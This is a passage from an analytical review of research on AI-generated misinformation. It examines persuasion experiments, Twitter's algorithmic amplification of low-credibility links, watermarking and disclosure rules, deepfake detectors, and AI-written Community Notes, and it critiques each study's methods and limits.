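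In addition, the experiments tested arguments about policy, while most of the posts that Corsi and colleagues counted were pictures. A viewer may believe a fake photograph of an explosion within a second, without being given any argument, because nothing seems to be at stake. So neither the small effects of political persuasion nor the large effects of conversation establish whether such images are harmful.

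Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts after talking to the model. Arguments against a conspiracy theory made the posts considerably more accurate, but arguments for it had little effect on them. If real users behave the same way, people whom a model persuades of a conspiracy theory may persuade few others.

Tadepalli goes further and argues that persuasion in studies has not turned into persuasion in the real world. That is a fair reading of the public record, though a successful campaign might stay hidden, and a one-point shift would be hard to detect in an election. The line between conversations with AI and social media feeds is also blurring. According to a 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public, and users bring chatbots into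 public arguments on social media.

### Genuine content dismissed as fake

Loss of trust is harder to test, because an experiment has to show that people reject things that are true. In an early attempt, *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. More viewers were uncertain than deceived, and those who were uncertain trusted news on social media less. This fits Corsi's hypothesis, but the researchers could randomly assign only the videos, not the uncertainty, so people who already distrusted the news may have been quicker to doubt the clip. Lower trust in news on social media is also not always a mistake.

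Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians can exploit distrust by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned of real political scandals and then saw the politician's denial. These denials won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but mostly failed when they had seen it on video, and they did not reduce general trust in the media. People still treated video as strong evidence at the time, but the experiments predate the video generators of 2025, which make such denials much more plausible. The result for video may not hold once most people know what those tools can do.

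The persuasion studies also give reason to doubt that exposure alone destroys trust. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, participants whose model argued for a conspiracy theory reported more trust in AI than those whose model argued against one. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to feel misled. People who don't notice a deception have no reason to become suspicious, so distrust is more likely to start when they discover a fake or hear that fakes are everywhere. In that case, it would depend on publicity as well as on the number of fakes in circulation.

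Researchers could test the "clear risk" directly by showing one group harmless AI images and another group ordinary photographs for several weeks, then asking both to judge a mixture of genuine and fake news pictures. If Corsi and colleagues are right, the first group would reject more of the genuine pictures.

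## How platforms spread false content and how it can be corrected

Corsi (2024), in *Evaluating Twitter's algorithmic amplification of low-credibility content*, examined whether Twitter (now X) gave more views to posts that linked to unreliable websites. The study did not look at AI-generated content, but it is relevant to the threat-multiplier argument. A platform's recommender system, the software that decides which posts each user sees, affects how far a falsehood spreads, whether a person or an AI made it.

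### Twitter's recommender system

Corsi collected about 2.7 million English-language posts from 14 days in January 2023, 2.1 million on COVID-19 and 600,000 on climate change. He kept those that linked to a website with a credibility score, a number from 0 to 1 that combined ratings from several services. He classed websites scoring 0.4 or less as low-credibility and those scoring 0.6 or more as high-credibility. This left 87,769 low-credibility posts and 187,643 high-credibility ones, together about a tenth of the collection.

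Popular accounts get more views whatever they post, so a simple comparison of low-credibility and high-credibility posts would mislead. Corsi therefore sorted the posts into 16 groups, using four bands of engagement (likes, replies and so on) and four bands of the author's follower count, and compared the views of the two kinds of post within each group. He repeated the comparison on 1,000 random resamples of the data to see how stable the difference was.

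Low-credibility posts got more views than high-credibility ones on both topics, by 19.2% for COVID-19 and 95.8% for climate change. They got more views in 84.4% of the COVID-19 resamples and 97.9% of the climate change ones. Most of the gap came from posts in the top band for both engagement and followers, where low-credibility posts on climate change averaged 9,197 more views than high-credibility ones.

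| Low-credibility posts compared with high-credibility posts | COVID-19 | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | +19.2% | +95.8% |
| Top band for engagement and followers | +30.2% | +129% |
| Change when both link to right-leaning sites | +6 points | +24.3 points |
| Change when both link to left-leaning sites | +0.03 points | +6 points |
| Change when both come from verified accounts | +155 points | +138 points |

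The last three rows show how many percentage points each condition adds to the overall difference. Among verified accounts, for example, low-credibility posts on COVID-19 got roughly 174% more views than high-credibility ones. Language that an automated classifier scored as highly toxic added 9.9 points on one topic and 15.2 on the other, while mild or moderate toxicity had no consistent effect.

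Corsi interprets the political result as a sign that the recommender system may have exposed users to right-wing content. The comparison does not quite support that, because it compares unreliable right-leaning sites with reliable right-leaning ones. It shows that low credibility was a larger advantage on the right, but not whether right-leaning posts as a whole got more views than left-leaning ones.

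The verification result applies only to the old ticks, which Twitter gave to prominent accounts to prevent impersonation, and not to the ones it had begun to sell. Corsi warns that malicious users could buy the new tick to gain reach, but he cannot test this with his data. The later X study included bought ticks and found only a small advantage after adjusting for follower counts.

### Why the study cannot isolate the algorithm

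Corsi observed what people saw on Twitter and inferred what the algorithm had done, but several other things could have produced the same numbers. For example, the top follower band has no upper limit, so it groups accounts with a fairly large following with accounts that have millions of followers. If the unreliable sites' posts came from the larger accounts, they would get more views without any help from the algorithm. This is a serious worry because most of the effect lies in this band.

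Comparing posts with equal engagement is also a problem, because people can only like a post they have seen. Suppose two posts have 100 likes each, but the low-credibility one has 10,000 views and the other has 5,000. The algorithm may have promoted the low-credibility post more, but people who saw it were also half as likely to like it. Corsi acknowledges that engagement, followers and views may increase one another, and that public interest in a subject can also raise views.

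A post that links to a website rated as low-credibility isn't necessarily false. The most common low-credibility site in the COVID-19 data was Rumble, which hosts videos from many people. Someone may also link to an unreliable story to rebut it.

A stronger test would randomly assign some users to a feed without the recommender system and compare what they see with what other users see. Only the platform, or researchers working with its users, could run it. Twitter later published parts of its system, but outsiders could not reproduce the neural network that does the final ranking. Corsi concludes that platforms should go beyond publishing code and let outsiders replicate and stress-test the whole system.

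If the pattern is real and also holds for AI-generated posts, the algorithm would probably give little extra reach to fakes from obscure accounts, even if there were many of them. The main concern would be the few falsehoods that widely followed accounts share.

Corsi also suggests replacing engagement-based ranking with "bridging" systems, which favour content that people with different views both value. This would give users' judgement more weight in deciding what spreads. In *Crowdsourcing the Mitigation of disinformation and misinformation*, Corsi, Seger and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2024) examined another form of user control, the spontaneous moderation in Reddit's communities. Moderation by users predates generative AI, and *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) traces it to Wikipedia, whose users have long managed its content, and to Reddit, which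 hands some control to its users. A weakness of self-moderation is that a community's members may share the same false belief. A bridging system is meant to avoid this by requiring agreement between people who usually disagree.

### Disclosure instead of bans

Corsi told the nuclear security audience that reactive, top-down measures had often fallen short, and listed remedies for each stage of information's path. At the generation stage, companies could watermark content, release models responsibly and limit access to the chips needed to develop AI. As content circulates, platforms could improve detection, watch for coordinated accounts and let users check facts. Media literacy and "prebunking" could make the people who receive it harder to fool.

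In the X paper, Corsi and colleagues think outright bans on AI-generated content may be excessive because so much of it is satire. They prefer rules that require people to disclose where content came from or to add machine-readable marks, since these inform viewers without suppressing the content. They would consider restrictions on political manipulation, sexually explicit material and other malicious uses.

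They did not count the satire, but the case against a ban hardly depends on its exact share. The proposed exceptions are harder to assess. Restricting sexual fakes makes sense even alongside a disclosure rule, because a label does not help the person depicted. Political manipulation is much harder to define, because a clip mocking a president is both political and satirical, and somebody would have to decide which clips count as manipulation.

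The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, made disclosure a legal duty. Article 50 requires companies that provide generative models to mark their output in a machine-readable form. It also requires organisations and professionals who publish deepfakes to disclose them, with lighter duties for obvious satire and art. People acting privately are exempt from the deepfake rule, so it doesn't cover many of those who post fakes on social media. The Act's original timetable applied both duties from 2 August 2026.

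A watermark is a signal that a generator hides in its output so that software can recognise it later. It works only if the generator adds it and nobody removes it. Someone who wants to deceive people can use an open-source model that adds none. A missing watermark therefore doesn't prove that an image is real, but viewers who get used to seeing labels on AI images may start to assume that unlabelled ones are. Labels also describe how an image was made, not whether the claim attached to it is true. A genuine photograph with a false caption, still the most common kind of visual falsehood in Community Notes, would carry no label.

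Limiting access to chips is the least developed of these proposals. It might slow the training of new models, but it can't remove the ones people have already downloaded, and small models can already write persuasive text. It seems too late for this approach to work against misinformation, though it may help with other dangers.

### Detectors

Detection does not require the fake's creator to cooperate, but it has to keep up with the generators. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six detection systems on about 21,700 images from Community Notes, half of them AI-generated and half genuine pictures with false captions. Three of the systems were specialised detectors and three were general models that can interpret images.

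All six systems caught a smaller share of newer fakes than of older ones. RINE, a specialised detector, caught 75% of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. Gemma 3, a general model, fell from 82% to 62%. The systems wrongly flagged genuine images at a fairly stable rate throughout.

Even a detector with a stable error rate can give mostly false warnings when most images are real. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 images in a feed are AI-generated. At the error rates of GPT-5-mini, the most accurate system in the test, a detector would catch 55 of them and wrongly flag 135 real images, so about 70% of its warnings would be false. A platform that displayed every warning would teach its users to doubt real images.

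These were hard images, and the researchers used the detectors without retraining them. The detector that Livernoche and colleagues trained for the Canadian election did much better on the kind of posts it was built for. Detection can probably still help people decide what to examine first, provided someone keeps retraining the detectors. Watching for coordinated accounts avoids part of the problem because it relies on how accounts behave, not on whether a picture is real. But generative AI makes coordination harder to detect too, because accounts in a network no longer have to post the same words.

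### Community Notes

Corsi and colleagues expected detectors to struggle and recommended human judgement of the kind Community Notes provides. The programme's bridging algorithm shows a note to everyone only when raters who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful.

Visible notes seem to slow a post's spread. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. In another study they cite, notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author deleted the post. In a third, 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate.

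Yet Chrysidis and colleagues cite an analysis finding that introducing Community Notes across the platform did not significantly reduce engagement with misleading posts, probably because the notes came too late. The findings are compatible, because if a post already has 80% of the reposts it would get without a note, cutting the rest by 46% lowers the total by only 9%. Most misleading posts never receive a published note, because only about 11.5% of proposed notes are published.

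Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated videos received their first proposed note after a median of 11.3 hours, compared with 9.1 hours for real videos with false captions. Once someone had written a note, raters were more likely to reach agreement if the video was AI-generated, but they still did so for only 36% of these videos, compared with 30% of the real ones. In a nuclear emergency, even a note that raters agreed on could arrive after people had decided whether to leave.

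Corrections also appear to do little to stop people from posting more misleading content (*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, 2026), although notes may limit the spread of a particular post.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose Community Notes, while human raters still decide which ones appear. By that November, eight AI accounts were writing 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). Miller and colleagues report that by June 2026, X's own AI system, Community Writer, was writing 52% of them. They help run Community Notes, so they are assessing their own product, although they have published the system's code and X publishes the notes data.

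The Community Writer takes in posts that users have asked about or flagged, searches for evidence and drafts several notes. Other models then reject drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve. If the first few ratings of a published draft are poor, the system deletes it to save the raters' time. When both the Community Writer and someone else proposed a note on the same post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. The daily number of notes rated helpful, including those by people and AI, rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived.

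AI-written notes address the two main weaknesses of Community Notes, which are delay and the small number of notes that reach the public. They also illustrate a point Corsi later made with CARMA, that abilities that help an attacker can also help a defender. On 42% of the posts that have a helpful note, only AI had proposed one. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI's note and were satisfied with it. Some people may instead have stopped writing notes because AI has usually written one first.

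In an outside test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts, using ratings from 42,521 users. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes. This advantage was smaller among raters closer to either political extreme, especially on the right. 13% of the AI notes became visible, compared with 18% of the human notes, apparently because X let AI writers see a post only after users had flagged it, so their notes arrived later and collected fewer ratings.

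The AI notes had little or no advantage over human ones on posts about AI-generated content, and this exception is the result most relevant to Corsi's subject. Li and Bakker suggest that their AI note writer does best where authoritative sources already exist, as in medicine. A note about a newly invented picture of an explosion would have no such source to cite.

Ratings measure whether people find a note helpful, not whether it is correct. In October 2025 an AI writer proposed a note that wrongly dated an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of the draft spread anyway, CJR reports, and led people to reject genuine footage. Senator Ted Cruz relied on the draft in a post that he later deleted.

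### Preparing the audience

Media literacy teaches people how to judge what they see, and prebunking warns them about a false claim or a manipulative technique before they meet it. Neither depends on identifying each fake as it appears, which is an advantage in a fast-moving crisis. For example, the authorities near a nuclear plant could tell residents years in advance where official instructions will come from and what kinds of false reports to expect.

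Interventions against misinformation risk teaching people to distrust everything. Earlier research cited in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* found that prominent interventions reduce false beliefs but also increase scepticism. A resident who has learned to doubt alarming messages might ignore a real order to evacuate. Trials of these interventions should therefore test whether people still believe genuine warnings, as well as whether they reject fake ones.
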